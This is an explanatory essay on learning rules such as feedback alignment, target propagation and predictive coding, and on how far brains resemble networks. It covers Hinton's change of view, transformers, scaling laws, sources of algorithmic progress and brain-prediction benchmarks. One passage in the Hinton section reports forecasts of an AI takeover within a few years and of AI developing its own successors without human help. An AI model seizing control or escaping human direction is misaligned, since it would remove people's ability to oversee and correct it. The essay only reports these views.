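**Feedback alignment** removes the need for matching weights by using fixed random weights in the backward path. Lillicrap and colleagues proposed it in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016). Suppose the small network sends its output error back through a weight of 0.3 instead of v, which is 0.6. The hidden unit's error signal becomes −0.24 instead of −0.48, so w still rises, but half as far. If the random weight were −0.3, w would move the wrong way. In a larger network, about half the feedback weights start with the wrong sign, but the network usually learns. The random feedback shapes the early weights, which in turn shape the activity of the hidden units. The later weights adjust to that activity and gradually align with the feedback weights. The error signals reaching the hidden units then move the early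 weights in a useful direction. The method still needs signed errors and a backward phase.

**Target propagation** sends back desired activities instead of errors. The output should have been 1, which would have required a hidden activity of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, instead of 1. The hidden unit therefore adjusts w to bring its activity closer to 1.67, using only information available at that unit. To find such targets, the network needs a second set of weights that learns to run each layer in reverse, and these learned inverses are never exact. Suppose the inverse multiplies by 1.5 instead of 1.67. Then even when the output is already right, the inverse gives a slightly wrong target, and the hidden unit changes when it shouldn't. Difference target propagation corrects for this by running the inverse on both the desired output and the actual one, then adding the difference between the results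 to the current hidden activity: 1 + 1.5 − 0.9 = 1.6. When the two outputs agree, the difference is zero and the hidden unit doesn't change.

**Predictive coding** began as a theory of vision by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard (1999), in which some neurons predict the activity of others and separate neurons signal the prediction errors. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that such a network can approximate backpropagation. During training, the input is fixed at 2 and the output at the right answer, 1, and the hidden activity settles at the value that minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors. That value is about 1.18, between the 1 that the input predicts and the 1.67 that would predict the output correctly. This leaves an error of 0.18 at the hidden unit and 0.29 at the output. The hidden error is exactly 0.6 times the output error, the same relation that backpropagation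 gets by multiplying by v. Each weight then changes according to the activity on one side of it and the error on the other. But settling uses v in both directions, so the method still needs some form of matching weights, and the network has to settle again for every example.

**Prospective configuration** starts from that settling process. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neurons first settle into the activity they should show after learning, and the weights then change to make that activity permanent. In most accounts of learning, the weights change first. The paper's example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing, but the smell is unchanged. Backpropagation responds to the missing sound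 by weakening the connections that both expectations share, so next time the bear expects less smell too. Under prospective configuration, the shared neurons become less active before any weights change. The smell is then stronger than predicted, and the connections that predict it strengthen to compensate.

In simulations, Song and colleagues found that this reduced interference between old and new learning, and that it helped when examples came one at a time or the task changed. It also reproduced several patterns from experiments on human and animal learning that backpropagation did not. Predictive coding networks behave this way if allowed to settle fully. So the departure from backpropagation, which Whittington and Bogacz had tried to keep small, may be useful. However, the simulations used small networks, and scaling up is a difficulty for all four proposals.

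### Results on large tasks

*Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018), by Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues including Hinton, is the best-known early test. It compared backpropagation with feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation on handwritten digits, on small photographs in ten categories, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Because shared weights are implausible in a brain, the researchers used networks in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image but learns its own weights. They also removed a step in which earlier versions of difference target propagation had used backpropagation near the output.

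Most of the methods did well on the digits, but not on ImageNet. Backpropagation got 71.4% of the ImageNet test images wrong without weight sharing, and 63.9% wrong in a convolutional network. Feedback alignment got 93.1% wrong, and the simplified form of target propagation got 99.3% wrong. Random guessing would get 99.9% wrong.

Of the features of backpropagation not known to exist in the brain, matching forward and backward weights turned out to be the easiest to replace. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout and colleagues also trained the backward weights, using rules that move them toward the forward weights without copying them. On ImageNet, their networks did almost as well as backpropagation. Etter says that sign symmetry, in which the backward weights share only the signs of the forward ones, also comes close in some cases. A brain could plausibly use either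 method, but both keep the rest of backpropagation, including the separate backward pass and the signed errors.

*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) used an automated search to choose a different learning rule for each layer, and its best network classified 60.5% of ImageNet images correctly. That is a record for bio-inspired rules and far above anything in the 2018 test, but it is close to what AlexNet achieved with backpropagation in 2012. In *μPC*, Innocenti and colleagues (2025) trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Earlier predictive coding networks had become unstable after a few layers.

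*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no published learning rule without backpropagation-style error signals had matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet task, or on a language model comparable to the GPT series with similar computing power. It adds that several methods have narrowed the gap by approximating the gradient, but all of them still broadcast an error signal.

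These results come from engineered networks, and brains might still use the same learning rules. Engineers have spent decades choosing network designs, starting weights and chips that suit backpropagation, so any other rule starts at a disadvantage. A brain also has far more connections than any network in these tests, and evolution has already set up much of its wiring.

### Teaching signals in dendrites

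Some more direct evidence has come from living brains in the past few years. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have two sets of input branches, or dendrites. The dendrites near the cell body mostly receive signals coming up from the senses, while the apical dendrites, which reach toward the surface of the brain, receive much of the feedback from higher areas. Several theorists have therefore suggested that a single cell could compute its output near the cell body and receive its error in its apical dendrites, without a separate backward phase. Etter describes a circuit that might control this. One type of inhibitory cell normally blocks signals from the apical dendrites. A second type, which responds to rewards and attention, can silence the first and briefly let those signals through to change synapses.

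Francioni and colleagues looked for such signals in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, first released in 2023. They connected a computer to two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern on a screen toward a target angle, activity in the other turned it away, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. Because the experimenters had set these rules, they knew what each neuron should do, which they could almost never know in a natural task. They recorded from cell bodies and apical dendrites at the same time. The difference between the two recordings carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs for the two groups, and it predicted how each neuron's activity would change during learning.

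A broadcast signal such as dopamine could not easily do this, so the finding supports any theory in which neurons receive individual instructions, including target propagation and predictive coding as well as backpropagation. The neurons in the experiment also controlled the screen directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden ones. The hard part of backpropagation is getting a useful error to units several steps away from the result.

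Cortical neurons may use more than one learning rule. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on apical dendrites grew stronger when they were active at the same time as nearby synapses, while those on dendrites near the cell body grew stronger when they were active as the cell fired. Blocking the cells from firing reduced the changes near the cell body but not those on the apical dendrites.

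### What engineers gained by ignoring the brain

Michael I. Jordan, a statistician at Berkeley, was a doctoral student when Rumelhart began working on backpropagation. In 2014 answers to readers' questions, reproduced in FastML's *Michael Jordan on deep learning*, he recalled that the group had previously used only learning rules that a brain could plausibly follow, such as strengthening connections between cells that are active together. Rumelhart dropped that restriction, "and suddenly the systems became much more powerful." Jordan concluded that engineers should not limit themselves to "cartoon models" of a science that nobody yet understands.

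He went further in an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, calling it "patently false" that deep learning made use of an understanding of how the brain processes information. He thought neuroscience would need decades or even centuries to find the deep principles. He didn't want to ban brain metaphors. In the early 1980s the idea of a highly parallel brain had helped computer scientists think beyond machines that do one thing at a time, but he thought it had not been useful since.

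Jordan was there, but his recollection is one person's account of one group. The 2018 comparison is stronger evidence, because Bartunov and colleagues kept the network and data the same and changed only the learning rule, and the biologically plausible rules performed much worse. Jordan therefore seems right about the source of the progress, and he was also right that engineers did not have to wait for the neuroscience. This does not settle whether the brain does anything similar, though Jordan told Gomes it was "pretty clear" that it does not.

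Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, again including Hinton, disagreed in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020). They accepted that the brain does not run the textbook procedure. But the brain must also work out how a synapse deep inside the network should change to improve the result, and the cortex is full of feedback connections whose role in learning is poorly understood. They proposed that feedback nudges neurons toward better activity, and that each synapse then learns from the difference between the cell's activity with and without the nudge. This difference already contains the error, so no cell has to transmit a separate error signal. Target propagation and predictive coding both fit this description.

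The proposal answers the strictest objections, but it is hard to refute because so many mechanisms would count as an approximation of backpropagation. Testing it requires evidence like the dendrite recordings, which are still few. If it is correct, backpropagation would be another case, like temporal-difference learning, in which engineers developed a method before neuroscientists found something like it in the brain. Artificial and biological learning would then differ less in mechanism than Jordan thought, though their origins would still be just as different.

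### Hinton's change of view

Hinton worked for decades on both backpropagation and the question of how the brain learns. As late as December 2022 he published the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false data. He offered it partly as a model of how the cortex might learn. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he recalled that he had always assumed making artificial networks more like brains would make them smarter. In early 2023 he decided that digital networks already had something better than brains did.

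One reason he gave was that digital networks can share what they learn. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, explained that thousands of identical copies of a model can each train on different data and then average their weight changes, so that every copy gains what all of them learned. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a synaptic strength from one would be useless in another. They have to use language, which is far slower. His other reason was backpropagation itself, which in his words "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". In interviews that year he pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 held far more facts than any one person. He took this as a sign that backpropagation might be a better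 learning algorithm than the brain's.

The first reason is strong and would hold whatever rule the brain uses. The second depends on what "better" means. GPT-4 stores more knowledge per connection, but it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people still learn many things from far fewer examples. A rule that packs a lot of data into few connections might work poorly for an animal with many connections and little experience.

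Hinton changed his forecast at the same time. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer did. Days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", that is, between 2028 and 2043. He was forecasting AI that surpasses people, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. He revised his forecast because he had seen what the new language models could do and had stopped treating their differences from the brain as a defect, not because of any discovery about the brain.

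His more recent statements are somewhat more urgent. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he said people have only "a couple of years to adapt" to the alien beings they are creating. At a lecture series in Toronto in November, he said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Some headlines that month attributed a figure of three years to him, but it came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the same event and sees a high risk of an AI takeover within that time. Hinton himself said that AI might become smarter than us within ten years, and that he finds it frightening that Christiano thinks it could happen in the next 18 months, according to *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026). Ten years from 2026 is still within the range he gave in 2023.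 A week later he gave no date, but *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that he thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

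## Transformers and scaling: what drove the progress of language models

The language models that changed Hinton's forecast use the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating text. Developers have since trained transformers with far more computing power and better data, and then rewarded them for solving problems whose answers a program can check. The use of rewards is the only one of these steps with much of a link to research on brains or animals, and that link is old and indirect.

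### From translation to the transformer

In 2014, neural translation systems used two recurrent networks, which read or write one word at a time while updating a running summary. An encoder compressed the source sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers), and a decoder wrote the translation from it. The vector had the same length however long the sentence was, so long sentences lost detail. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this limit in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Their system kept a vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder scored each vector's relevance and used the scores to take a weighted average.

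In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2024, Bahdanau said the idea came from translation exercises he had done at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. So the inspiration was his own experience of translating, not a finding about the brain. Bengio suggested the word "attention" in one of the last rounds of editing.

Recurrent networks still had to process words one at a time, because each step depended on the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped recurrence and relied on attention alone. A transformer passes information between all the words of a text at once, so a graphics processor can work on every position in parallel during training. The model scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test that measures overlap with human translations, more than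 two points above the best earlier systems, and took much less time to train.

The central formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network multiplies each word's vector by three sets of learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are the tables of all the queries, keys and values. To score every word against a given word, the network multiplies the given word's query by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, because longer queries would otherwise produce such large scores that one word took nearly all the weight. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The given word's output is the weighted average of all the values.

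Take the sentence "Ann hurt herself", with vectors of two numbers. Suppose the query for "herself" is (2, 1).

| Word | Key | Score | Score / √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |
| herself | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |

The output is about (3.1, 0.5), which is close to the value of "Ann". After this step, the vector for "herself" mostly carries information about who the word refers to. These numbers are invented, but training would find weights that produce a similar pattern if it helped to predict text. Real models use much longer vectors and run many such calculations in parallel in each of dozens of layers.

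The formula does not account for word order, so on its own it would give each word the same result in "Ann hurt Bob" and "Bob hurt Ann". Transformers therefore add information about position to each word.

### Buonomano's case that transformers are unlike brains

In his essay for The Transmitter, Buonomano argues that transformers are unlike brains for three main reasons. One is that they have no internal dynamics, the continuing activity that gives a brain short-term memory and a sense of time. A transformer does not need working memory because each word it writes is added to its input. To illustrate the lack of a sense of time, he describes asking ChatGPT to wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada, which it could not do without running a separate program.

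He also objects that position tags record the order of words but not how long the gaps between them were. Attention did have an engineering benefit, because it links distant words directly, whereas in a recurrent network the error signal has to travel back through every intervening word and often fades on the way.

Buonomano's third reason is that neurons would have to multiply one set of activities by another, which he calls awkward at best. An ordinary layer multiplies activities by weights, which stay fixed after training. In the example above, the score of 4 for "Ann" comes from multiplying a query by a key, and both depend on the sentence. He also does not think the mechanism resembles what cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention, which selects information according to expectations or goals.

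These are good reasons to think that the mechanisms differ, although the first depends on what counts as part of the system. A chatbot normally stores the keys and values of earlier words while it writes, so the running program retains information even though the trained network does not change. Buonomano adds that returning to recurrent networks would not necessarily make AI more like the brain, since newer recurrent designs such as Mamba also use operations with no clear parallel in neural circuits.

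Other researchers have since found parallels between transformers and the brain. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens (2022) gave a transformer position signals that it updated at each step as it moved through a space. Its units developed patterns like those of place cells and grid cells, which represent location in the hippocampus and a neighbouring area. The researchers also showed that the transformer's mathematics closely matched an existing model of the hippocampus. However, they got this result by restoring some of the recurrence that Vaswani and colleagues had removed.

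In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie (2025) start from the idea that any memory needs accurate, detailed content and labels for finding it that are easy to tell apart. Attention uses keys as the labels and values as the content. Gershman and his colleagues argue that the brain may also separate the two, perhaps with keys in the hippocampus and values in the cortex, and that this could explain some puzzling results about human memory.

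Both papers weaken the claim that transformers and brains have nothing in common, but neither is evidence that attention came from neuroscience. Bahdanau and colleagues were trying to fix a translation system and did not need a theory of the hippocampus. A parallel can arise because brains and engineers face the same problem, or because transformers became famous and neuroscientists looked harder in the brain for their parts than for the parts of designs that failed.

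### What a scaling law predicts

Transformers became general-purpose language models through pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure of success, called the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the tokens in a test text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30, so a lower loss is better.

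A scaling law predicts this loss before anyone trains the model. The best-known one is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula, named after their largest model, Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the additional loss from having too few weights and too little data.

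Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP), so the two models used similar amounts of computation, 5.9 × 10²³ and 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla, despite its having a quarter of the weights, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. An influential 2020 scaling law, from a team led by Jared Kaplan, had implied that developers should spend more of their computing budget on extra weights and less on data.

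The constants apply only to the data and methods of the time, and when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the published results in 2024, they got different ones. Developers now train relatively small models on far more data than the Chinchilla balance recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. More importantly, the formula predicts a model's loss, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss.

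### Separating computing power, data and better methods

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the computation used to train notable AI models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 1,600 times as much as Chinchilla used. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

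Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Researchers usually measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from published results that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

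Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested which inventions had produced this gain. They trained small transformers, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra computation it took to reach the same loss. The newer nonlinear functions, position signals, learning schedules and optimisers each saved less than half the computation, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain.

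They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017, at several sizes. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer, but for a harder target it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and got these gains:

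- **Replacing LSTMs with transformers:** 352-fold
- **Moving from the 2020 scaling advice to Chinchilla's:** 3.7-fold
- **All the other improvements they counted:** 2.6-fold

These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, which is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%. The transformer's 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation, because the largest network trained had only 29 million weights. Still, the trend is clear enough to suggest that the transformer mattered more than dozens of small refinements.

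*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for why the biggest gains appear only at large scale. Researchers knew that computing budgets were growing, so they may have looked for methods that would work better with more computation. With fixed budgets, they might have found different methods.

Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with data, but Patel and Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined a published model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on the whole web, and its makers trained a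 classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

The two results are compatible. The oldest design Patel and Han tested was GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison begins after the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Both studies are small. Patel and Han suspect that data for large models needs less careful filtering, and that the main benefit of newer designs was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment cannot measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise argues that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name, because much of it could come from better data.

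More recent estimates of efficiency gains are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, so that models that had never taken the same test could be compared. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, counting all gains that computing power cannot explain, including those from data. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is under a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

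Some of this progress could still come from growth in computing power, because new methods look better when developers also train larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small when a company compares its methods with those of the year before. In his hypothetical example, a company that has tripled its training budget measures a threefold gain in efficiency, compared with the 2.5-fold gain it would have measured on a fixed budget.

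### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

After pretraining, developers now give models many mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. In one common method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. Models trained this way learn to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer.

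Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so comparing it with ability gives a rough idea of how much reinforcement learning adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index that combines many capability tests, while o3, a reasoning model, scored 149. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives further examples from Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The models were tested under different settings, so small differences may not mean much, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

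Progress in pretraining has since sped up again. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the same data that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden change may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train each model, so the data cannot show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

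The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes most of the progress to pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. This fits the o3 result if reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use what it has already learned, which is roughly how Raschka describes it. But the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning are then hard to separate, because each depends on the other.

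### Which of these innovations came from neuroscience

| Innovation | Where it came from | Did a finding about the brain lead to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A bottleneck in machine translation | No |
| Transformer | The need to train on many words in parallel | No |
| Scaling laws | Curves fitted to the results of training runs | No |
| Better optimisers and normalisation | Work on faster, more stable training | No |
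| Mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each token | Research on dividing tasks among networks | At most by analogy: one 1991 paper modelled separate visual pathways |
| Better training data | Web scraping, filtering and experiments | No |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Reward learning plus automatic checkers | Indirectly: experiments on animal learning influenced the early field |

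The last row is the least certain. Sutton and Barto drew on animal conditioning, but comparing finished solutions does not require the running value estimates used in temporal-difference learning, and the ability to check millions of answers automatically did not come from biology.

Buonomano thinks neuroscience also inspired other techniques, including dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network cannot memorise its examples. He compares this to synapses failing to transmit. Dropout's inventors, however, said in 2014 that their motivation came from a theory about why sexual reproduction evolved. Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off in their experiments, as developers of large language models commonly do, because a network that sees a vast amount of text has little chance to memorise it.

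A transformer still has layers of simple units and stores what it learns in the strengths of their connections, as Rosenblatt's perceptron did. These features cannot explain why transformers did better than recurrent networks, which had them too.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, the co-inventor of temporal-difference learning, observed in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress stalled, and more general methods that could use growing computing power overtook these programs. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human strategy. In speech recognition and vision, learning from data beat hand-designed rules about sounds and edges. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving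 with more computation, and stop trying to build the contents of minds into their programs.

The progress of language models mostly supports him. Transformers assume less about language than earlier systems did, and they gained more from scale. But the lesson is about which kind of method works best, and it does not show that developers already have every method they need. LSTMs were also general learning methods, but if the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues is even roughly right, without the invention of attention a company that kept enlarging them would have needed hundreds of times as much computation by 2023. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), bases its forecasts on computing power but includes a separate term for better algorithms, because each year developers get more from the same computation and data.

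Sutton himself does not think today's language models are enough. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to replace language models. Training on checkable tasks is a partial step in that direction, though it starts from a model built on human text.

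Sutton's lesson is also compatible with drawing on neuroscience. He warns against copying the detailed contents of a mind, such as a list of features that some visual area detects. But a general learning rule found in the brain would be the kind of method he recommends, provided that it kept improving with more computation.

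## Brain-prediction tests: whether better models resemble the brain more

Although engineers did not base the transformer on the brain, networks could still become more like brains as they improve. This once seemed to be happening in vision, because the better a network recognised objects, the better researchers could use it to predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Networks have since become much more accurate, but their brain-prediction scores have levelled off or, on some tests, fallen. Language models show a similar pattern during training. The scores also measure resemblance less directly than they seem to.

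### How researchers score a model against a brain

Researchers show the same images or sentences to a model and to an animal or person. They use electrodes or a scanner to record the brain's responses, and they also record the activity of the units in one layer of the model. No unit corresponds to a particular neuron, so for each recording site the researchers find the weighted sum of model units that best matches the site's responses, which is called a linear map. They use the map to predict responses to items they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the predictions are useless.

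As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has two units, A and B, and the fitted map for one neuron is 5 + 10A + 5B impulses per second.

| Held-out image | Unit A | Unit B | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Car | 1 | 3 | 30 | 40 |
| Face | 3 | 1 | 40 | 30 |

Both columns of responses average 25. Multiplying the prediction's difference from 25 by the recording's difference from 25 for each image gives products that add up to 300. A perfect match would have given 500, so the correlation is 0.6.

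Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a neuron responds slightly differently each time the animal sees the same image. The highest score this noise allows is called the noise ceiling. Researchers estimate it from how well repeated recordings agree, or from how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. If the ceiling here is 0.8, the normalised score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Some papers square the correlation to get the share of variance explained, which would be 56% here, so readers cannot compare scores between papers without checking which measure each one used.

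Brain-Score, a public leaderboard that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies this procedure to any vision model submitted to it. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) describes Brain-Score's main test of the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. The test uses 2,560 images and recordings from 168 electrodes. It fits the map on 90% of the images, checks it on the other 10%, and repeats this ten times.

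### Vision models improved, then stopped becoming more brain-like

Early evidence for a link between accuracy and resemblance was strong. For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT while the animals saw 5,760 images of objects such as boats, chairs and faces, in varied positions and against unrelated backgrounds. They tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. Among about 2,000 networks tuned to categorize the objects, accuracy correlated at 0.78 with how well the networks predicted IT responses. The most accurate networks predicted these responses as well as networks tuned to predict them.

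Yamins and colleagues also built a larger network, without training it on any brain data. Its last layer explained 48.5% of the variance in IT that was not due to noise, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model that knew the category of every object predicted IT less well, so the network must have shared more with IT than the ability to name objects.

Brain-Score's first results seemed to confirm the link. ImageNet accuracy correlated with IT prediction at 0.92, although the link was weaker among the best models. Five years later, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys and found that the trend had reversed (*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, 2023). For example, a network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses no better than one with 74.3%.

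Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, extended the comparison to hundreds of networks and three benchmarks:

- On Brain-Score's IT test, the best scores rose until networks reached about 70% on ImageNet and explained about half of the variance. Beyond that accuracy, the best scores fell.
- The second benchmark used recordings that mapped how strongly different parts of an image drove IT neurons. EVA-02, a 2023 network that recognises objects better than people do, matched these recordings no better than a small network from 2019.
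- The third compared the parts of an image that networks relied on with the parts that people marked as important. The best network captured about half of the variation in people's maps, and more accurate networks did much worse.

Linsley, Feng and Serre think accurate networks have learned to use clues that people mostly ignore, such as background textures and watermarks. An experiment from the 2023 paper supports this. The researchers trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on parts of an image that people had not marked. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others, so training seems to explain more of the mismatch than architecture does.

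The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for a plateau. The trend lines follow only the best-scoring network at each level of accuracy, so a few networks determine where the peak falls. The recordings in the 2023 study also covered only 28 images, and the neurons came from regions chosen for their response to faces.

Gokce and Schrimpf avoided the first problem by training more than 600 networks themselves, with controlled amounts of data and computation. According to their fitted curve, the average prediction score for four visual areas levels off at 0.48 out of 1 as training computation increases. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP would raise the score only from about 0.42 to 0.45. The same increase would raise behavioural alignment, which measures whether networks confuse the same objects as primates do, from about 0.39 to 0.54. Networks can therefore make more human-like mistakes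 without their internal activity becoming much more brain-like.

The most recent study, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf's *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), also found a plateau. It tested the same collection of networks on eight datasets, including human brain scans. Scores rose with the amount of training, then levelled off on all eight. The fitted curve could not have described a fall, but larger networks left out of the fitting stayed close to it. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual cortex, had a large lead when training images were scarce, but lost it as other networks received more data.

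However, the plateau may partly reflect a shortage of brain recordings. When Gokce and colleagues used more recordings to fit the linear map, scores rose more than they did with any change to the networks. On four of the datasets, the fitted curves would reach a perfect score with unlimited recordings. That is a long extrapolation, but it means 0.48 is not a fixed limit on how similar these networks are to the visual cortex.

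### Language models match the brain's language areas early in training

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening to text. On one dataset, the best transformers predicted nearly all the variance that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, but scores on other language tasks showed no such link. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is also built for prediction.

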